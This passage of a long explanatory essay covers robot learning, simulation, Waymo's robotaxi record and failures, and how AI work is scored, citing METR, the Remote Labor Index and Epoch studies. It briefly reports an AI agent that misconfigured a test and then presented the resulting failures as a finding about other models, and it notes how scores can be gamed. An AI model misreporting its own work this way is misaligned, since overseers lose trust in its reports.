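The prediction test also doesn't measure how well a policy recovers from its own errors, because each item starts from a situation that a competent person created. On the real robot, a small error changes the next camera image, and the policy may soon be in a situation that no demonstration contains. Some policies in the experiment failed because they never started to move. This could happen if demonstrations begin with a pause. "Stay still" is then a very accurate prediction at each moment of the pause, but a robot that follows it will never start.

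Within each kind of policy, lower error went with more success, but the number of demonstrations tracked success at least as closely. This may explain why *EgoScale* found that error predicted performance well, since it compared versions of one model trained on different amounts of data. An engineer can use the error to check that a model is learning, but has to run robots to find out which of two different models works better.

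### Practising in simulation

Engineers can generate experience in a simulator instead of recording more of it. The simulator calculates how a robot and its surroundings would move, and thousands of copies of the robot can practise in it at once without breaking anything. But the policy may learn to depend on details that are true only of the simulator.

Domain randomisation reduces this danger by making the copies different. In each one, the program chooses random values for properties such as friction, weight, motor strength, sensor delay and lighting. If ξ stands for the values in one copy, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise the average reward over all of them:

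maximise over θ the average of R(π_θ, ξ), with ξ drawn at random

If every simulated glass of water has a coefficient of friction of 0.6, a policy that always presses with 2.94 newtons will never drop one, but it will drop a wet glass in a real kitchen. If the friction varies between 0.3 and 0.8, the same policy drops many of the simulated glasses. To do well, a policy then has to press with at least 4.9 newtons or detect the slip and respond. If the simulation also includes paper cups that buckle at 4 newtons, always pressing that hard is a bad solution too. But with too much variation, a policy may become slow and overcautious because it prepares for every possible surface.

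This worked for walking first because walking is easier to simulate. Engineers know the lengths and weights of the robot's parts, its feet touch the ground in only a few places, and the next step can usually correct for a foot that lands a centimetre off. Goldberg explains that handling an object involves many changing contacts, small deformations of the material, and friction that depends on microscopic surface features. If a fingertip and table together have a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, a simulator that puts the table 0.2 mm too low gets the force wrong by 2 newtons. Errors like these cause much of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy moves from the simulator to a real robot. Unrealistic images, sensor noise and motor delays add to it.

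The gap between simulation and reality has narrowed for some kinds of handling. In May 2025, NVIDIA's *Bridging the Sim to Real Gap for Industrial Robotic Assembly Applications* described an industrial arm that assembled gears after training only in simulation. In a later NVIDIA method called SPARR, a policy learns the general strategy in simulation, and a second stage deals with discrepancies on the real machine. NVIDIA explains that these arise because real surfaces aren't perfectly smooth and sensors don't behave as specified.

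A main theme of NVIDIA's announcements at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November 2026 was the move from simulated walking to simulated handling. According to Docca, its new training software, Isaac Lab 3.0, can model cloth, cables and a strawberry that deforms in a robot's grip. Another company, MicroAGI, used the software to train an arm to swap network cables. NVIDIA also presented GR00T 2, a robot model trained on both robot and human recordings. It averaged 71% success across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each and 95% after five. Without any demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once. That is a lenient measure, since a robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

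These figures come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run such simulations. They show that engineers no longer think contact is impossible to simulate, but they don't include a success rate for handling cloth or food after training only in simulation.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

A learned world model is a neural network that can replace a simulator's equations. It predicts the next camera image from the current one and a motor command. Engineers can feed each prediction back into the network to train or test a policy without a robot.

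A learned world model can predict how cloth folds without anyone having to write down the rules. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used a version of the company's video generator Veo to predict which versions of a robot policy would do best. They reported that the predicted ranking largely agreed with the results of more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Ranking policies is easier than training one, because a policy trained in a world model for long enough may learn actions that work only in that model.

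Learned simulators are also limited by the shortage of data. *From Tokens to States* (2026) explains that such a model needs recordings that show which action caused which change, and estimates that about 10⁹ such samples exist, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text. The model also needs recordings of failures, because a network trained only on hands successfully gripping a glass may predict that any grip will hold. *WALL-SS*, a world model from 2026, was therefore trained partly on recordings in which a robot went wrong and recovered.

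Errors also accumulate. If each predicted second has a 98% chance of matching what a real robot would experience, a one-minute prediction has only about a 30% chance of matching throughout. These predictions are therefore much safer for training policies on short movements than on long chores.

### Whether simulation brings formalisation back

Every conventional simulator, including the one that trained Figure's balance controller, is a formal description. A robot that learns to fold cloth in a simulator needs someone to have described cloth mathematically, but not folding. Simulation therefore does not support the claim that people must first state a skill as rules, but Brian Cantwell Smith's point about omissions applies here too. Success in a simulator only shows that a policy suits the designers' model, just as a proof of correctness only shows that a program matches its designers' model.

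Randomisation weakens this objection, because the designers no longer need the exact friction of a glass, only a range that includes it. It can also prepare a robot for causes they haven't modelled. A robot that has learned to stay upright under random pushes in simulation may also cope when a dog bumps into its leg, even if the simulator contains no dogs. But the designers still choose what varies, and a robot trained in a simulator without liquids will never learn there that a duvet can be wet, however many copies of the simulator they run.

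Recordings of real events include the effects of things that nobody thought to describe. If spilt water made a sheet heavy and the worker lifted it differently, a network can learn from this without a theory of wet cloth. But a recording contains only what the sensors detected while they were running. A cat under the duvet, for example, may be missing from both the simulator and the recordings. Engineers can add one to the simulator once they have thought of it, and robots at work will eventually record one, but the first robot to encounter one will have had no practice with it.

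## Reliability in use, and arranging the environment to suit the machine

A robot that has never encountered a cat under a duvet may pull too hard the first time, yet make the next 999 beds without trouble. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does and who has to find it. Suppose a hotel robot makes 95 of every 100 beds properly but cannot detect which five it made badly. A cleaner still has to check all 100 rooms, which takes much of the time the hotel hoped to save. If the robot reports its failures, the cleaner visits only five rooms. Neither robot would be suitable for lifting a frail person out of bed, because one fall in 20 attempts is far too many.

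### How errors accumulate over a long job

Clearing up a kitchen might take fifty steps, such as opening a cupboard or picking up a cup. As with the toys in Figure's test, a robot that succeeds at each step with probability p finishes the whole job with probability p⁵⁰, which is about 61% when p is 99% and about 95% when p is 99.9%.

This sum leaves out the possibility of putting a mistake right. Suppose that after a failed step the robot notices the failure and can try again in a fraction d of cases. The chance s that it eventually completes the step is then

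s = p + (1 − p) × d × s, so s = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

If d is 90%, the results for fifty steps change a great deal:

| Success per step | Whole job, no repairs | Whole job, 90% of failures noticed and retried |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 58% |
| 99% | 61% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99.5% |

A robot that fails at one step in ten but usually detects the failure does almost as well as one that fails at one step in a hundred and never detects it. Engineers can therefore improve a robot as much by having it check for errors as by making its movements more accurate.

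The formula overestimates reliability because it treats each attempt as independent of the last. A robot that failed to lift a wet glass because it misjudged the friction will probably fail again unless it changes its grip. The sensors also miss some mistakes, and some mistakes break things. If one step in a thousand does permanent damage, the robot can finish at most about 95% of its fifty-step jobs, even if it recovers from every other error.

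### GEN-1 on short, repeated jobs

The best published success rates for learned policies come from short jobs. GEN-1 reached 99% on three of these, with about an hour of robot data for each. On the same three jobs, GEN-0 had reached 50% for servicing robot vacuum cleaners, 62% for packing phones and 81% for folding boxes.

Generalist AI says these comparisons are like for like, so the jobs stayed the same, but the model's data and training methods both changed. The company also chose the jobs, and says others it tried fell short of 99%.

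Generalist AI filmed long runs in which nobody stepped in, including runs of 86 T-shirts, more than 200 vacuum cleaners and over 1,800 rounds of packing blocks. If each round of blocks had a 99% chance of success, the odds against 1,800 successes in a row would be about 70 million to one. Either the robot was far more reliable than 99% at this job, or it corrected its own mistakes. The company describes similar corrections when the robot packs sets of car parts. If a washer slips in the gripper, the robot may set it down and pick it up again, push it partly into its slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. The company says these movements go well beyond anything in the training data, but gives no figures for how often they work.

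Even a robot that succeeds 99% of the time needs regular human help. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, so at that rate it would get one wrong about every 26 minutes. That may be acceptable in a factory. If an inspection catches each bad pack and a worker needs a minute to fix it, one worker could look after about two dozen robots.

### Why the average is a poor guide to rare situations

A phone-packing robot meets much the same situation every time, whereas a car on a city street faces a long tail, meaning a large number of situations that are each rare but together fairly common.

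Suppose one city has 1,000 kinds of odd event, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. A second city has a million kinds, each met once in a billion miles on average. In both cities a car meets something odd about every 1,000 miles, so a car that handled all odd events badly would have the same average record in either place. But after 10 million miles, a fleet would have met practically every kind of event in the first city and only about 1% of the kinds in the second. Even after 271 million miles, it would have met only about 24% of the second city's kinds.

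A system's average so far therefore doesn't show how fast it will improve. In the second city, a car that had to learn each kind of event separately would still be meeting new ones after decades. It would need much less experience if it could generalise, for example from avoiding a mattress in the road to avoiding a ladder.

Rare events can also matter far more than their small effect on an average suggests. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers covering 271 million miles would have about three. With so few deaths expected, a company's cars can drive that far and still leave it knowing little about how they compare with average drivers in the worst accidents.

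### Robotaxis on ordinary streets

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest test so far of AI in an open physical environment. It carries passengers without a driver in 15 American metropolitan areas, on streets full of other traffic. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, most of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the cities where it operates:

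| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and they include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of distance driven in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Because the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

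Waymo did this analysis itself, but peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. The estimate for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating them doesn't prove that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

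Even with these limits, the record suggests that a machine can cope where people have not listed every relevant possibility. Nobody has listed everything a pedestrian in San Francisco might do, yet Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

One such crash shows what the comparison can miss. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. Waymo calculates that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. That may well be right about reaction time, but a careful driver might have slowed down before anyone ran out,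 because other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are supposed to behave around schools.

### Remote helpers and the San Francisco power cut

When a Waymo's software is uncertain, it can send a question to a person in a remote assistance centre. The person answers or advises, and the car goes on driving itself. In the arithmetic of repairs, the helpers raise d as long as they have time to answer, because they give the car another chance where it would otherwise be stuck.

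On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But in some cases the software also asked a helper to confirm that the car could go. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose well above their usual number, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service an hour later.

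Suppose a company has 800 cars that each send its helpers one question every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Four helpers can keep up. If a power cut makes each car send a question every ten minutes, the company needs 40. A team of ten would fall behind at once, even though the cars handle junctions as well as they did before.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. During those hours, 829 of its vehicles spent some time there. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve the vehicle in at least 63 cases. It also reports that Waymos held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to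 two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That distinction helps Waymo decide what to fix, but it matters less for judging whether machines can manage in an open environment, because the helpers are part of the system that produced Waymo's good record. Nobody outside the company knows how much the helpers contribute, since Waymo declined to tell the city how many it has per vehicle.

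Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic lights, and a way to notify the cars that a whole district has lost power. These changes should help in the next power cut. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that an earthquake, flood or fire could also leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the streets.

### School buses and roadworks

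Stopped school buses have caused more persistent trouble. In Texas, drivers must stop when a bus shows its red lights to pick up or drop off children. By late January 2026 the Austin school district had recorded 23 cases of Waymos passing such buses, and the violations continued after a December software recall meant to prevent them.

Human checks can turn a correct decision into a mistake if the person checking is careless or cannot see the scene properly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes one such case. On 12 January, a Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a question to a helper in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The helper wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did no better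 that morning.

Stopped school buses are common, although Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, described an earlier school-bus violation as an "edge case", according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses every week, so its engineers had plenty of examples to work with, and the rule is simple enough to state in a sentence. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the December remedy had worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* includes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. If so, the problem was a practical one that took several attempts to fix.

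Freeways are a better example of a long tail. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told reporters that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026, after its cars had driven into closed construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to address the problem. Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

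Waymo later returned to the freeways. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered the same closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has solved the problem. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has also stopped freeway rides in its other cities. Waymo says the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

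The ban is consistent with Waymo's crash figures, which compare its cars with human drivers on surface streets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. A company can keep improving its average while its cars still mishandle situations that contribute little to it.

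The three cars near Burlingame also show that failures in a fleet aren't independent. Human drivers who misread a row of cones mostly do so for individual reasons, such as tiredness, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so they are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. The shared software also lets engineers send any fix they find to every car.

### Making the environment simpler

Traffic lights, lane markings and signs exist to make driving easier, and several of Waymo's failures happened when these aids were disrupted. The power cut put out the lights, and roadworks replace the usual lanes with cones and temporary signs. Engineers can try to build a car that copes with every such disturbance, or arrange for it to meet fewer of them.

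The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the second approach "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space in which a robot can work. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi extends the idea to any environment that people adapt to a machine's abilities. His example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a closed box with racks and water jets, in which a very simple machine can do the job, rather than a robot that scrubs plates at a sink as a person does. The dishwasher needs no cameras or model of dirty plates, but a person still has to load it.

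A factory cell works the same way. A fence keeps people out, and every part arrives in the same place and position, so a robot can repeat a fixed movement all day. Market Business News, citing International Federation of Robotics figures, reports that about five million industrial robots were at work in 2025. In some warehouses, robots carry shelves across a floor that engineers have divided into a grid and marked with codes. Such a floor comes close to Haugeland's description of a formal game, with definite positions, a list of legal moves and hardly any outside interference.

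Mapped service areas are a weaker kind of envelope. Waymo chooses which streets to use, records their lanes, kerbs and signals in advance, and has mostly avoided places with snow, but it doesn't rebuild the streets.

All these methods change the environment so that a formal description of it is complete enough. A better detector could help Brian Cantwell Smith's cyclist, who is stuck at the traffic light, but the city could instead put a button on a post. The button works without improving the machine's model of bicycles, as long as cyclists know to press it.

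### Surroundings that people have already arranged

People simplify their own surroundings too. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, the AI researchers Philip Agre and Ian Horswill argue that an account of intelligent action has to include the customs and arrangements that make it easy. They call an environment described in this way a "lifeworld". A shopper in an unfamiliar supermarket can find butter without searching every shelf, because supermarkets keep it in a dairy section visible from a distance.

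Their best example is sterility in hospitals. Staff cannot see whether an instrument is sterile, and testing each one before use would be impractical, so they arrange the hospital to make testing unnecessary. They treat a wooden tongue depressor as clean if it is still in its paper wrapper and as dirty if it is in the bin. They sterilise critical instruments after each use and disinfect surfaces on a schedule, whether or not the surfaces are dirty. A nurse who follows these customs can work safely without detecting germs, and a robot could do the same.

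Agre and Horswill list many other arrangements that keep one decision from interfering with another. People do different jobs in different places or at different times. A screwdriver doesn't stay attached to the last screw, so it is ready for the next task. Cooks don't have to remember whether they have broken the eggs, because they can look in the bowl. Where an important condition is hard to notice, communities often add a warning, such as the smell gas companies add to natural gas.

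Arranging the environment weakens the argument from open-ended situations. In principle, indefinitely many facts could matter to somebody making breakfast, but people have spent generations arranging kitchens so that very few usually do. A robot in a kitchen benefits from this work. If it is trained on recordings of people in ordinary homes, it can learn where things belong without anyone writing the customs down.

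Some of the arrangements suit only human bodies. The smell of gas, for example, can't warn a robot that has no chemical sensor. The arrangements also last only as long as people maintain them. Agre and Horswill note that hospital workers would keep washing their hands even if the hospital had no patients for a while. A robot that relies on these arrangements depends on the work of maintaining them, which its success rate doesn't measure.

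### A humanoid robot at BMW

BMW's trial of the humanoid Figure 02 at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used a flexible machine in a well-arranged workplace. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and put them on a fixture for other robots to weld. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) reports that over ten months in 2025 the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

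The robot's surroundings made its job much easier. BMW deliberately chose the body shop, where automation was already common and transport robots delivered nearly all the material. It added barriers and partitions for safety and improved the hall's 5G coverage. BMW Group says that movements learned in the laboratory transferred to the production line faster than expected. Such transfer is easier in a factory than in a home, because the engineers know in advance which parts the robot will handle and where they must go.

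Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the reliability targets for its robot. The robot had to place three parts to within 5 millimetres in an 84-second cycle, place all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and need no human intervention during a shift. Assembly Magazine points out that Figure released no data on how well the robot met these targets.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, so 1,250 hours works out at roughly 150 seconds per cycle. That is much slower than the target, but the hours may include time when the robot was waiting for the line. At this pace a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so a robot that only just met the 99% target would make two or three mistakes per shift. To meet the target of no interventions as well, it would have to correct those mistakes itself.

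### Whether success in an arranged place supports the boundary

The BMW trial provides little evidence about whether AI works only where people can reduce a situation to a formal description. The parts, fixture, tolerance and timing were all fixed before the robot arrived, which is what we would expect if that were true. But we would expect the same if the limit on AI were merely practical, since companies naturally start where success is easiest. BMW would probably have put barriers around a much more capable robot too, because a heavy machine can hurt people.

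Robotaxis are more informative. Waymo's record on surface streets is strong evidence against the claim that machines need a complete description of their surroundings. A defender of the boundary could say that Waymo has formalised its cities by mapping them, but a map that records the kerb doesn't show which pedestrians are about to step off it. Keeping out of snow removes one broad source of difficulty but leaves pedestrians, cyclists and drivers as unpredictable as before. The trouble with roadworks and school buses supports Smith's more modest point that whatever a model leaves out, or gets wrong, is still there when the machine acts.

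A better reply for the defender is that the cars may succeed because remote helpers supply judgement whenever a situation falls outside the formal description. The 7,000 dark junctions suggest that the cars can manage a good deal without help, although Waymo hasn't said how many of those crossings a helper had to confirm. If the number of helpers per car falls steadily while the service expands and its safety record doesn't worsen, the helpers cannot be the main reason for its success.

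Another useful measure is how much the environment must be arranged for the same kind of job from one year to the next. In BMW's next project at Spartanburg, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the newer Figure 03 will take unsorted parts from large containers and put them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. If it does this reliably without additional barriers or helpers, machines will be doing some of the sorting that previously had to be done for them. Waymo went the other way, at least for now, when it restricted its cars' environment by taking them off the freeways.

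Homes will probably be harder to adapt to robots than factories are. Helix 2.5 worked in 30 homes that nobody had rebuilt for it, but finished only 56% of its attempts. A household could raise that rate by keeping the toy basket in the same place and the floor clear of cables, as many owners of robot vacuum cleaners already do. For a busy family, this is worthwhile if it takes less time than the chore. A frail person who lives alone may not be able to do it, and would need a robot that can work in the home as it is.

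## Work whose success is hard to define or score

A robot in a frail person's home could learn to make her bed, and anyone could check the result. It would be much harder to judge whether the robot was looking after her well. The same difficulty arises in work that doesn't involve the physical world. A program that plans history lessons handles only text, yet teachers can't fully say what makes a lesson good, and they may disagree about one they have all watched. If AI does well only where success has an exact definition, it will do badly at messy work even when all of it happens on a computer.

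### Why trial and error needs a score

Reinforcement learning can favour a model's better attempts only if each attempt has a score. In a common version, a model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares each score with the average. Training encourages attempts that score above the average and discourages those that score below it, more strongly the further the score is from the average. Suppose a model tries an algebra problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight attempts score the same, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

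Such scores are easy to produce in mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with the known one, or run a piece of code and check its output. Engineers call these scores verifiable rewards. If a person had to spend ten minutes judging each attempt instead, a million attempts would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work.

For other kinds of work, scores that are easy to measure tend to leave out much of what matters. A camera can show that a floor is clear, but a robot could pass by sweeping everything on it, including the jigsaw, into a cupboard. A test the next morning shows what pupils remember of a lesson, but a teacher can raise the marks by drilling the answers, and a lasting interest in history may take years to show. Experts also disagree about the quality of research papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge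 the same submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Sometimes the score is exact but arrives too late to be much use in training. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter about planned park and water projects. The money is easy to count, but if each result took a year to arrive, a model could not be trained on new results very often.

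### METR's messiness ratings

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made an early attempt to find out how much messiness matters. It tested models released between 2019 and early 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of the same tasks. It then rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, resources were limited or the environment changed during the work.

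Among tasks that took people equally long, the models did worse on the messier ones. But Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at similar rates on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This looks more like a delay than a barrier. Across all the tasks, the length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. If a model could manage only a quarter of that length on messier tasks, and both lengths kept doubling at this rate, performance on the messier tasks would be about 14 months behind.

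However, a computer scored every task in the study, including the messiest. The ratings therefore show how models performed under awkward conditions on tasks with a well-defined result, and provide little evidence about work without one.

### Code that passes its tests

The same piece of software can be judged by an exact standard and a loose one. Automatic tests check what the code does, while a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether other people can read and extend it.

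METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none that a project could accept unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work.

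METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) made a larger comparison using real maintainers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those, so the looser standard is also noisy. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68. Even then, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

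AI may also be improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. The share of changes that passed the tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted approval rate. METR considers this weak evidence, with good reason. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when the analysis includes only the best models of their time, and it is reversed in one of the three projects. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR says that better instructions could probably fix many of the faults.

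### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested much more open-ended work with newer models. They gave AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out long jobs by themselves, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

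The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after testing them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

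This happened even though other AI models repeatedly reviewed the drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to start again. Vague standards were only part of the problem, since the agents also broke rules that any program could check, such as the conference's nine-page limit.

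Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading AI-written work, and may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a loose standard to a much wider range of work to measure how much remote work AI can automate. It uses 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid for, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people compare each AI result with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version. They reach the same verdict 94.4% of the time, so a standard that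 is hard to write down can still be fairly easy to agree on.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest score on the index's leaderboard. Part of the gain may come from better tools and bigger budgets. The spending limit rose from the original $30 per project to $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised each result so that Fable 5 could revise it.

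Vague standards don't fully explain the failures on the index. At launch, nearly half of the failed projects had amateurish work, which takes judgement to detect, but more than a third were incomplete and about a sixth had technical faults such as corrupt files. Some early successes were logos and advertisements, where taste matters a great deal, while current models still can't transcribe music, which has a fairly definite right answer. Practice, tools and the kind of data a model was trained on also matter.

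The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or that nobody can judge until much later, and every project came with a brief and all the necessary files. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that such tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria, while an employee's work would have to meet all of them. They were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement or picking up a style from examples. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs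 returned nothing, then reported this as a finding about their abilities. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

### Scores that come from human judgement

Engineers don't have to define success exactly if people can recognise it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a movement that is difficult to specify in a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A network learned to give each clip a score r that would predict these choices:

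probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A's score is 2 higher than B's, for example, the network predicts that the person will choose A 88% of the time. The robot then practised by trial and error, with the network scoring its attempts. About 900 choices were enough, and making them took the person less than an hour. The person gave only verdicts, as the grocer did with the peaches. AI companies have since used the same method to train chatbots.

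Written criteria give a model more detailed feedback than a single preference. For a research paper, the criteria might be that the conclusion follows from the evidence and that the experiments rule out the main rival explanation. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the score is the weighted share the paper meets. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained language models this way on medical and scientific questions, and reported better results than with an overall rating from an AI judge.

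METR's 2025 comparison left open whether AI judges could replace automatic tests on messier work. The Center for AI Safety has tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, adjusting it to match people's verdicts on earlier models, which had about 3% of their projects accepted. The judge accepted far too many of the newer models' projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% accepted by people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

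Reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another, so for training, the order in which a judge ranks the attempts matters more than the level of their scores. If a judge gives every attempt 10 points too many, the average also rises by 10 and the differences stay the same. That is encouraging, although ranking models by their results on a whole set of projects is easier than ranking eight attempts at the same floor plan.

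AI is also improving across a wide range of less exact work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the American government's catalogue of occupations. They found mostly broad, continuous improvement, with little evidence of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a gain of 6.2 percentage points over its previous model on its own test of long assignments in consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

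### A written criterion can be gamed

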